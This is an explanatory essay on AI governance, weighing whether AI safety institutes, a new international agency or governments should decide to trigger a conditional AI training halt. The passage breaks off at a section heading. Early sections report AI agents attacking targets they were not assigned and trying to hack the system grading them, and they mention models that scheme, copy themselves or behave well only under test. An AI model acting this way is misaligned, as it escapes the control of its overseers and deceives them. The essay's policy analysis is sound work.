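# AI Safety Institutes and the Decision to Trigger an AI Halt Treaty

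## What a conditional AI halt treaty is and why someone must decide

A conditional AI halt treaty is a proposed international agreement. Its parties would let the development of advanced artificial intelligence continue for now, but would commit to stop training the most capable systems once people come close to losing control of them. No state has signed one. No instrument measures how close loss of control is, so some person or body has to judge when it is near, and that judgement has to bind governments that may not like it.

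### What the halt would stop

The AI models behind chatbots and software agents are very large collections of numbers. During training, thousands of specialised chips run a model on enormous amounts of text, and later on practice tasks, adjusting its numbers slightly at each step until it performs well. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time, and only a handful of companies can afford to train new ones. A halt would stop this frontier training, but models already on the market could stay in use.

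Governments that want to single out frontier training usually count the arithmetic it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and often called "compute". The EU's AI Act classifies a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them, and sellers can refuse to supply them. But compute is a much weaker measure of danger. Researchers have observed that more compute tends to bring more ability, but this is not a law of nature, and two models of the same size can differ a good deal in what they do. Scholefield and colleagues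 therefore treat a compute threshold as a first filter, to be followed by closer examination.

### Loss of control, and why some experts fear it

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. A chatbot that insults its users does not qualify, because its owner can switch it off. The concern is about systems that work on their own for long periods, pursue goals their makers did not intend, and can prevent people from correcting them.

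The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which 33 countries contributed, lists abilities that researchers associate with such an outcome. The list, reproduced by Scholefield and colleagues, is: acting as an agent, scheming, working out what people think, awareness of its situation, persuasion, copying itself and adapting, developing AI, attacking computer systems, and general research. These abilities matter mostly in combination. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test. If it can also break into computers, it can copy itself onto machines its makers do not own, and if it can do AI research, it can help build a stronger successor. Experts disagree about how likely this is and how soon it might happen. Some think it could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

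Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave two more recent reasons for concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does a growing part of the work of building the next AI. Amodei worries that this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people can understand the results. The second is that during a test run by OpenAI that summer, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents went after targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack, and they tried to hack the system that was grading them.

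The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei argues that a later swarm, equally badly behaved but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The incident is solid evidence that agents can depart from their instructions as a group. Amodei's forecast also assumes that capabilities will keep growing quickly while behaviour fails to improve, which is what the two sides of this debate disagree about.

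### How a conditional halt differs from a ban

An immediate ban halts development from the start and is lifted when someone shows that continuing is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, launched an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and the public supports it. The letter had more than 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. In a 2026 statement, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, went further and called on every country to immediately halt the most dangerous lines of development, above all recursive self-improvement.

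Unlike a ban, a conditional AI halt treaty lets training continue until a finding triggers a halt. This difference matters most when experts cannot agree, which on this subject is most of the time, because deadlock leaves a ban in place but lets training continue under a conditional treaty. A conditional treaty is much easier for governments to sign because it requires little of them at first, but it depends far more on someone being able and willing to speak up in time.

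There are positions in between. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as the race allowed, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to press ahead. Amodei proposes only "pacing", which limits the speed of progress and explicitly does not mean halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That amounts to a conditional halt for one company, which would itself decide whether the condition had been met.

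### From evidence to halt

Between a worrying test result and an idle data centre there are four steps.

1. **Evidence.** Someone gathers facts that bear on the danger. Much of this comes from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Incident reports and a company's internal records also count.
2. **Determination.** The deciding authority, meaning the person or body whose word settles the matter, makes a formal finding on whether the trigger has occurred. The trigger is the condition that brings the duty to halt into force.
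3. **Activation.** A legal step turns the determination into a binding duty. The treaty can make this automatic or require a political vote.
4. **Halt.** Each government orders the companies on its territory to stop, and the other parties check that they have.

Suppose a treaty requires a halt once a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal. Testers try this with a model still in training, and it succeeds in three attempts out of twenty, inside a simulated network with weaker defences than a real one. The deciding authority must then judge whether this result shows the ability the treaty's drafters had in mind. If activation is automatic, the duty to halt begins as soon as the authority says yes. If activation needs a vote, the governments whose companies stand to lose most have a chance to delay it. Even then, nothing stops until national officials give orders and companies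 obey them. The treaty can fail at any of these points, however good the original test was.

Something like the first half of this sequence has already happened inside one country. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split it into restricted tiers. So a government can move from evidence to a finding to a restriction. But these measures restricted access to finished models, not training, and no other state had to agree to them.

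### The AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are the public bodies whose current work comes closest to this task. They test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit in England. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and the European Union, with its AI Office, followed in 2024, and France in early 2025. Several have different names, and the British and American institutes have changed theirs.

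Testing is the best-known part of the institutes' work. In 2024, the UK and US institutes together examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which Scholefield and colleagues take as a sign that public bodies can audit frontier models and share their findings across borders. The institutes also work on testing methods. The UK institute has helped to develop "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks stay below a set limit, and it has published a template for one concerning cyberattacks. Much of the rest is guidance for other testers. In November 2026, for instance, the US institute sought public comment on a draft about measuring how much an AI's help increases a person's abilities, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) from NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute. The institutes are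 small for the subject they cover, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the American one as tiny.

Most AI safety institutes cannot give orders. Companies generally submit models to them by voluntary agreement, and an institute that finds something alarming can tell the company and its government, who then decide what to do. The EU AI Office is the main exception, since it also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A treaty that let the institutes trigger a halt would therefore give most of them a kind of power they do not have at home.

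The institutes cooperate through an international network, which dates from November 2024 according to AISI, the UK institute. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that year at which the members marked the completion of their first joint guidance. The guidance is about how to test models, including choosing what to measure, making results comparable, drawing out the most a model can do, and keeping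 proper logs. The network does not rule on whether a given model is too dangerous to build. The French institute advises evaluators to know, before testing, what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This advice applies rather well to a halt treaty, but no government has yet answered those questions for a halt.

### Why the question is live

Until 2026 this was mostly a topic for researchers and campaigners. In July of that year, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research might make AI systems too capable for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories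 wanted the means of slowing down to be ready, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

The employees were addressing a problem that no company can solve alone. A laboratory that stops by itself loses customers and staff to its rivals while they continue to advance the frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for a situation in which each side would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to. States face the same problem. Amodei concedes that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese companies.

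In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In the same passage, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he called for governments to make international coordination a top priority. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly backed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that the companies should slow down on their own if they meant it, and that otherwise the call was a bid to capture the regulators. Berkowitz also noted that nothing similar was happening in China.

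Governments have not gone as far. Later in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The White House did agree to a voluntary accord with six AI firms, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By the end of 2026, the heads of the leading American laboratories had accepted in principle that development might have to slow, but no two states had agreed on who would decide when to slow it.

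### Two questions inside the trigger

Applying a phrase like "too close to loss of control" requires judging both how near the danger is and whether the risk is acceptable. The first is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, and the second is a question of values, so they call for different kinds of authority.

Nuclear regulation keeps estimating a risk fairly separate from deciding how much risk to accept. Engineers estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to suffer damage, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has set a goal of keeping that figure below one in 10,000 per year. A more cautious country could choose one in a million without making any factual mistake about reactors. AI has neither an accepted way to make the estimate nor an agreed limit. Even if every expert put the chance that the next training run would end in loss of control at one in a thousand, a government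 hoping for new medicines and faster growth might accept that risk, while a government with no AI industry, whose citizens share the danger but little of the profit, might not. Further testing would not resolve their disagreement. Evaluators' expertise helps them estimate the risk but gives them no special standing to choose the limit.

Proposals for who should decide fall into four groups. The first would give the decision to the national AI safety institutes and their network. The second would give it to a new international body with its own staff. The third, a more traditional design, would leave it with governments, which would hear from scientists first. The fourth would leave as little as possible to anyone's judgement, either by writing measurable triggers into the treaty in advance or by dropping the condition and stopping now.

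## The case for letting the institutes decide

In November 2024, Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in TIME. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which are promises that take effect if a frontier model shows a specified dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in the journal *Science* that year.

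Barten left it to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries to decide how close to loss of control is too close, because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private laboratories. A halt would exempt AI built for a single task, such as climate modelling, and any more general model whose developer could show a regulator that its risk of loss of control was below, say, 0.002% per year, or one in 50,000. Barten described this as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors.

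### From the article to treaty provisions

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues, including Barten, developed the idea into a list of provisions. The treaty would ideally cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments build them.

The institutes would set the compute threshold above which AI development needs oversight, revise it, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures if they saw fit. This would give them a good deal of power, because these decisions determine which companies face inspection at all. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, and experts disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the compute used to improve and run the model afterwards. A practical reason to leave these decisions to technical staff is that better algorithms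 keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. Some researchers want the threshold revised every couple of months, which is much faster than diplomats usually work.

Testers from the institutes or other public bodies would evaluate and red-team models above the line during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The testers would have "grey-box" or "white-box" access, so they could examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The fullest access covers the model's weights, the signals that pass through it as it runs, and permission to train it further. Accredited private firms could audit the company's security and management.

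The institutes could also ask the developer for a safety case, but would not have to. The treaty requires that they "be convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk. If they determine that it does pose one, the states must ensure that its development is paused. The institutes would therefore gather the evidence and make the determination, and governments would carry out the halt. The provisions mention no political vote between these steps, which suggests that activation would be automatic. They are less clear about what happens if the institutes are neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to find that it is dangerous, in which case the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

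The paper's provisions also differ from Barten's article in that they pause one model at a time, whereas Barten foresees a general halt of unsafe training. Suppose a company's half-trained model is found to be able to copy itself to outside computers, and a rival two months behind is using much the same methods. Both would stop under the article's proposal, but under the paper's the rival could continue until its own model failed a test, and might take the lead in the meantime. The paper also widens the grounds for stopping beyond loss of control to include malicious use and other malfunctions. The Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, presents it as a continuation of the article and does not mention either change.

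A pause for a single model is easier to justify, because testers can point to what the model did. It also does much less harm if they are wrong. But it is poorly suited to a danger that comes from the whole field moving too fast, such as when AI speeds up AI research. Every model might then pass its own test while the overall danger grew.

The largest gap in the provisions is the lack of a rule for how several institutes would reach one finding. Scholefield and colleagues refer to "AISIs" in the plural throughout, which could mean that any single institute can stop a model, that most or all must agree, or that only the institute in the developer's country counts. Each reading would produce a very different treaty. The provisions also leave open what would end a pause.

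### Why the institutes

The most obvious reason to let the institutes decide is that they already have the technical skill. Whoever decides must be able to run hard tests on a model and tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI. Developers know their models best, but they have a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. Private testers such as METR and Apollo Research are also capable, but governments may not want to give them the most sensitive work. Scholefield and colleagues review research by Merlin Stein and others, who would let only public auditors with security clearances run tests of critical risks that need inside access.

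Security clearances matter here because evidence about loss of control is often also evidence about weapons. For example, a model that can escape a secured network could presumably also hack into one. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the institutes are well suited to evaluations that touch on national security because they combine technical expertise with connections to government.

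The joint UK and US tests of 2024 also set a modest precedent. Testers from the two governments worked together on models before the public could use them. But the two countries are close allies, the companies had agreed to take part, and nobody asked the institutes to decide whether training should continue. The UK institute itself has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

The strongest reason to let the institutes decide is probably that it would save time. Barten warned in TIME that one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. The rules would have to exist before then. If negotiators name existing institutes in the treaty, they do not have to wait for a new organisation to hire testers.

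Barten's point about public status is weaker. Institutes do not earn money from the models they test, but Adan, Guest and Araujo note that critics already find them too close to AI companies. Institutes are also part of governments, which may have their own reasons to keep training going.

### Accepting one another's results

Security clearances are also a problem because they are generally valid in only one country. Scholefield and colleagues draw on *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a summary of an expert workshop at Oxford, to point out that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. The institutes would then need mutual recognition, accepting each other's results without repeating the tests. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that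 a model tested by one institute gains credibility across the whole network and its developer avoids the cost of repeat testing.

Mutual recognition works well for ordinary product approval, but a halt treaty would strain it more, especially when an institute clears a model. If the US institute finds an American model unacceptable, the pause falls on an American company, and few other governments will complain. If it clears the model, every other country has to live with the risk based on tests that its own experts could not run. Under mutual recognition, missed alarms are therefore a bigger worry than false ones, because one institute that is lenient or under political pressure could clear a model for everyone. Since the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, most of the important findings would come from those two countries. China had no official national institute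 when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

Other institutes could at least check the evidence. Adan, Guest and Araujo favour sharing some test results so that institutes without access to a model stay informed, but they also explain why sharing may be limited. Companies may be less willing to volunteer for testing if they know the results will be shared. Governments may hold back anything that bears on national security. Institutes might also keep their best methods for drawing out a model's abilities secret, because others could use those methods to build stronger systems. That secrecy would complicate a halt decision, because a second team without those methods could get a much lower score and have no way of knowing whether the first team had made a mistake or was better at testing.

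Recognition also requires some agreement about what a result means. The first joint guidance from the network (now called NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), helps by directing evaluators to score every model's output by the same criteria. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, how to test AI agents, or how to test a model's behavioral tendencies, and a finding about loss of control would depend heavily on all three. AISI says the members plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

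### One institute or the whole network

The simplest arrangement would let each institute decide for its own country. It would have the access and the clearances, and its government would have legal authority over the company. But a strict institute would then stop its own country's companies while those under a more lenient one kept going, which is the problem the treaty is meant to solve. Making one institute's finding binding on every country would fix this, but it would also let British officials stop a training run in Texas, which the US Senate seems very unlikely to accept.

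A joint finding by the network would carry more weight abroad than one institute's finding, would be harder for a single government to suppress, and could draw on a wider range of skills. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that institutes could specialise, with one studying the internal mechanisms of models and another biological risks, since this may be more efficient than each spending a little on everything. *Safer together* also notes benefits of specialisation, but warns that institutes which rely on each other in critical areas could suffer badly if diplomatic tension ended the cooperation.

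The network's record so far suggests that a joint finding would rest on the work of a few members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each of the ten institutes did in three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents that July. In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore, for instance, ran the tests for all ten languages in the second exercise on its own platform. Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in the third. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, which was the latest the researchers found.

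Kenya's staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the exercise on agents, but Kenya did not run them, and the results were scored with other institutes' tools. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools that made them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues caution that the documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. Either way, if the ten members voted on a halt now, some would be relying on tests they had never been able to run themselves.

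### What the founding texts allow

The network currently has no power to decide whether to trigger a halt. It originated in the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union endorsed that May. The signatories express a "shared ambition" to develop a network and list steps that their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models "as appropriate". The statement contains no binding duties and no procedure for making decisions. The members describe themselves as "technical organisations" in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), adopted in San Francisco that November.

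Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo observed that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and was more a gathering than an entity. They proposed a core group of voting members and a small secretariat, probably with permanent places for Britain and the United States, but they did not want the secretariat to become a consolidated decision-making body. They also thought that others, not the network, should make the value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues conflicts with this view, because it asks the institutes to make that judgment.

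The network has since moved further from such a role. It dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, a change the UK government described as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and evaluation.

A treaty could give the institutes powers they lack today, individually or as a group, though countries would also have to change their own laws. But a halt treaty would have to include China and set a safety threshold, and including China changes which standards the group is suited to set. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares groups of countries that might write AI standards through their institutes. It rates the countries behind the Seoul statement high on expertise but low on legitimacy, and gives safety thresholds for frontier models as an example of what they could usefully set, because such thresholds reflect the values of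 like-minded states. With China in the group, the legitimacy rating rises to medium, but the example becomes plans for responding to incidents, a much less contentious subject.

All this partly weakens the argument about time. Naming the institutes in a treaty would spare governments the large task of building a corps of testers, but they would still have to negotiate which institutes belong, how they reach a joint finding, who pays, and what happens when the institute with access to a model disagrees with the rest.

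## The case for a new international body

An AI safety institute works for one government, and a halt treaty would require it to judge that government's rivals and its own country's companies. Suppose the US institute concludes that a Chinese training run is too dangerous to continue. It has no right to enter a Chinese laboratory, so its evidence would be limited, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect an attempt to hold China back. If the institute instead cleared an American run, the Chinese government would have to trust that officials who answer to the US Commerce Secretary had been willing to halt it even if the United States lost its lead. Even if the institute were honest in both cases, other governments couldn't tell an honest finding from a self-serving one, and the treaty would require them to give up something very valuable on the basis of such findings.

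Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and conclude that inspectors need physical access. A host government will tend to treat a rival's official as a spy, but it may admit an inspector it has approved from an organisation it has joined. States already accept such inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

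### The International Superintelligence Agency

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and the ISIA would supervise smaller runs. The ban would apply from the start, so the draft is not a conditional treaty. A conditional treaty could drop the ban and give an agency the same powers over frontier runs.

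All parties would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, and elect ten members of a 15-seat Executive Council. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would appoint a Director-General by a two-thirds majority to run the technical staff for a four-year term, renewable once.

Governments would report every planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to ISIA before it starts and supply all the training code. ISIA staff could examine the data under supervision and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The run could go ahead if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, although the agency could give itself more time. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility under continuous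 monitoring. A majority of the Council could approve a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, and both the accused and the accusing government would have to approve the inspectors.

Article IV contains the power most relevant to a halt. If monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the ISIA can order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. It could thus stop rivals that use similar methods, whereas the provisions by Scholefield and colleagues pause only one model at a time. The draft does not define "worrisome" or set a standard for how sure the agency must be.

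The Director-General can also change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. This could matter a lot if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If the Council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides.

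*A Tentative Draft* is less clear about who can overrule a pause. The Council oversees the technical staff and decides most matters by simple majority, so it could presumably lift a pause. No country has a veto, so the ten elected members could dismiss a Director-General whom all five permanent members wanted to keep. If a country breaks the treaty, the Council can require it to give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The parties would carry out these actions themselves, since the agency has no forces.

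### The newer version, with two vetoes

MIRI's newer text removes much of this independence. Scher and colleagues, from the institute's technical governance team, replace the ISIA with a Coalition Technical Body. Its Executive Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, which appoint the Director-General, pay the regular budget and must agree on every new decision. Each can also veto anything the technical body decides. The team reasons that the two countries lead in AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that changes are quicker when fewer parties have to approve them.

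The wording of the power to order a pause is almost unchanged, but the veto applies to it too. If the technical body told an American company to stop, the US government could cancel the order.

China would have some leverage in return. A run above 10²² FLOP cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, approve it in writing. Either country can therefore block the other's run before it starts, but neither can stop a run already under way if the other objects. This is a problem for a conditional halt, because much of the evidence for stopping would appear during training. China could still refuse to approve the next American run, and since companies train new models often, the refusal might soon bring the United States back to negotiations.

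### Two designs from 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a similar ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, but its parties would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency. The draft therefore does not specify who would appoint the agency's leaders. The parties would report the locations of their large concentrations of chips, but they would still have to negotiate access for independent evaluators. National governments would be responsible for stopping a run, and each would have to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for doing so.

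The agency's main power would be to adjust the compute limits and to lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and used safely. A conditional treaty, by contrast, needs someone to decide when a halt must begin. The agency would also do its own research on controlling powerful AI, so it might have to judge whether its own methods worked. A yearly conference of the parties in Geneva would review the same limits, and the draft does not specify who prevails if the two disagree. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a ban again in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

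*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that states set up an International AI Organization, modelled partly on the body that oversees civil aviation, to check whether each country's regulation of AI meets agreed standards. The organisation would certify countries rather than companies or models. It could not order anyone to stop training, but other states would refuse imports that depend on an uncertified country's AI, and could stop selling that country chips. Each state would have to pass these trade rules itself, so any government could in practice overrule the organisation by not applying them.

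Such an organisation would be poorly placed to notice that a particular model was close to escaping control and would have no authority over military AI. It could be more useful after a determination, by withdrawing the certificate of a country that refused to halt.

### Calls for an institution in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI organisation. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, takes up the idea and argues for a treaty-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The body would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share technology. It would have to both spread AI and restrain it, which might make it slow to call for a halt.

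A year later, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a US-led forum that would include other governments and independent technical experts. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary published by the National University of Singapore, calls this better than leaving each country to improvise, but criticizes the proposal for not mentioning the United Nations.

Within a week of Amodei's September essay on pacing, lawyers and former officials also called for international governance of AI. Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, published in the online journal Just Security, that the warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department. A day later, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk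 of AI*, published in TIME, that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü is a former head of the OPCW.

These precedents are a stronger argument for an international inspectorate than for an international judge. A chemical weapons inspector usually looks for substances and equipment whose purpose is well understood. An AI inspector could count chips in much the same way. But a finding that loss of control is near is partly a forecast, and an expert from a neutral organisation does not necessarily forecast better than one from a national institute.

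### Time, and countries that stay out

The most serious practical objection is that a new body may come too late. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1991, and it took effect only in 1994. Amodei warns of a dangerous swarm of AI agents within six to twelve months. The diplomats who wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty could also rely on an existing agency, the IAEA, to do the inspecting, and AI has no such agency.

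Arms control may be a poor guide to how fast frightened governments can move. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. Scher and colleagues want a text ready for such a crisis. They admitted in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and repeated this in the version published in July 2026. They propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence and transparency.

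Having a treaty text ready would save time, but this suits an immediate ban better than a conditional treaty. A conditional treaty needs its agency to detect the danger, and if the agency can be created only after a crisis, that may be the very crisis it was meant to warn of.

The inspectors would also have no access to countries that never join. MIRI replies that a coalition could deny these countries the means to compete. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines used to produce them. The coalition could offer members access to its computing clusters and restrict sales to everyone else. This would probably work for some years against a country with few chips, but less well against one that already has a large stock. A handful of researchers who moved to such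 a country could also help it considerably.

### Staff and secrets

A new agency would compete with the AI labs for a small group of people. Scher and colleagues think that thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. But David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that fewer than 150 could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

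MIRI proposes that the coalition pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. This might work well after a ban has ended their jobs. Under a conditional treaty, though, laboratories would keep hiring until the halt, and the agency needs its best testers before then. It would need at least some people the laboratories very much want to keep, though not 150 people who can build a frontier model, since testing one takes different skills and most chip inspections call for ordinary engineers.

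Those people would handle valuable secrets. A rival that obtained a checkpoint could run the model or continue its training without paying for the work already done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Under their text, governments would supervise and log the technical body's access to training data, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility.

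The harder problem is what to tell other governments. Under *A Tentative Draft*, the ISIA may share information about a declared run only if it finds a violation of the treaty. A run can comply with the treaty and still show worrying behaviour, so the agency could pause it without being allowed to show other governments why. They would have to take the decision on trust, which a new body was supposed to make unnecessary. The newer text lets the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Both could then check the findings, but each would also see into the other's most valuable technology, and all other governments would have to trust the two of them.

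### Capture by the largest members

Large countries could dominate a new body without controlling its votes. The ISIA's budget would follow a version of the UN scale, under which richer countries pay more, so a major contributor could threaten to withhold money. The Director-General's term would also be renewable. Under the newer text, a Director-General who had paused an American run would need American consent to be reappointed, which is a reason to avoid ordering such a pause. A single, longer term would remove that incentive but leave the veto in place.

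If each side had a veto, the technical body could no longer impose a halt on either of the countries that matter most. It would still give both governments a common set of facts, gathered by inspectors in both countries' facilities, and a government that wanted to ignore a warning would have to block it with the other's knowledge. This arrangement is much weaker than an independent judge, but better than two national institutes exchanging reports that neither side can check.

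### An interim body staffed from the institutes

Governments could avoid some of the delay by setting up a temporary body with testers on loan from the existing institutes. They did something similar for nuclear tests. The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions has never entered into force, but the preparatory commission its signatories created in 1996 has built and runs a worldwide network of sensors. An interim AI body could start with shared test methods and voluntary visits to laboratories while diplomats negotiate the permanent agency's powers.

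A body staffed by testers on loan from national institutes could begin work within months if the main governments wanted it to, and it would not have to outbid the laboratories for staff. But the testers would still have careers to return to at home, so the body would face much of the distrust that a new institution is meant to overcome. A fixed period of service, pay from a common fund and a ban on taking instructions from home would help somewhat. China has no official institute to borrow testers from, so the founders would also have to choose among the Chinese institutions that do similar work or let the Chinese government nominate people.

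## The case for governments deciding on scientific advice

There is a respectable case for giving governments the veto in MIRI's newer treaty text, although the veto is a defect if the technical body is supposed to act as a judge. On this view, scientists should say how near the danger is, and elected governments should decide whether to halt. Societies handle many other dangers this way. A volcanologist estimates the chance of an eruption, and a mayor or minister orders the evacuation.

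### Why governments should have the last word

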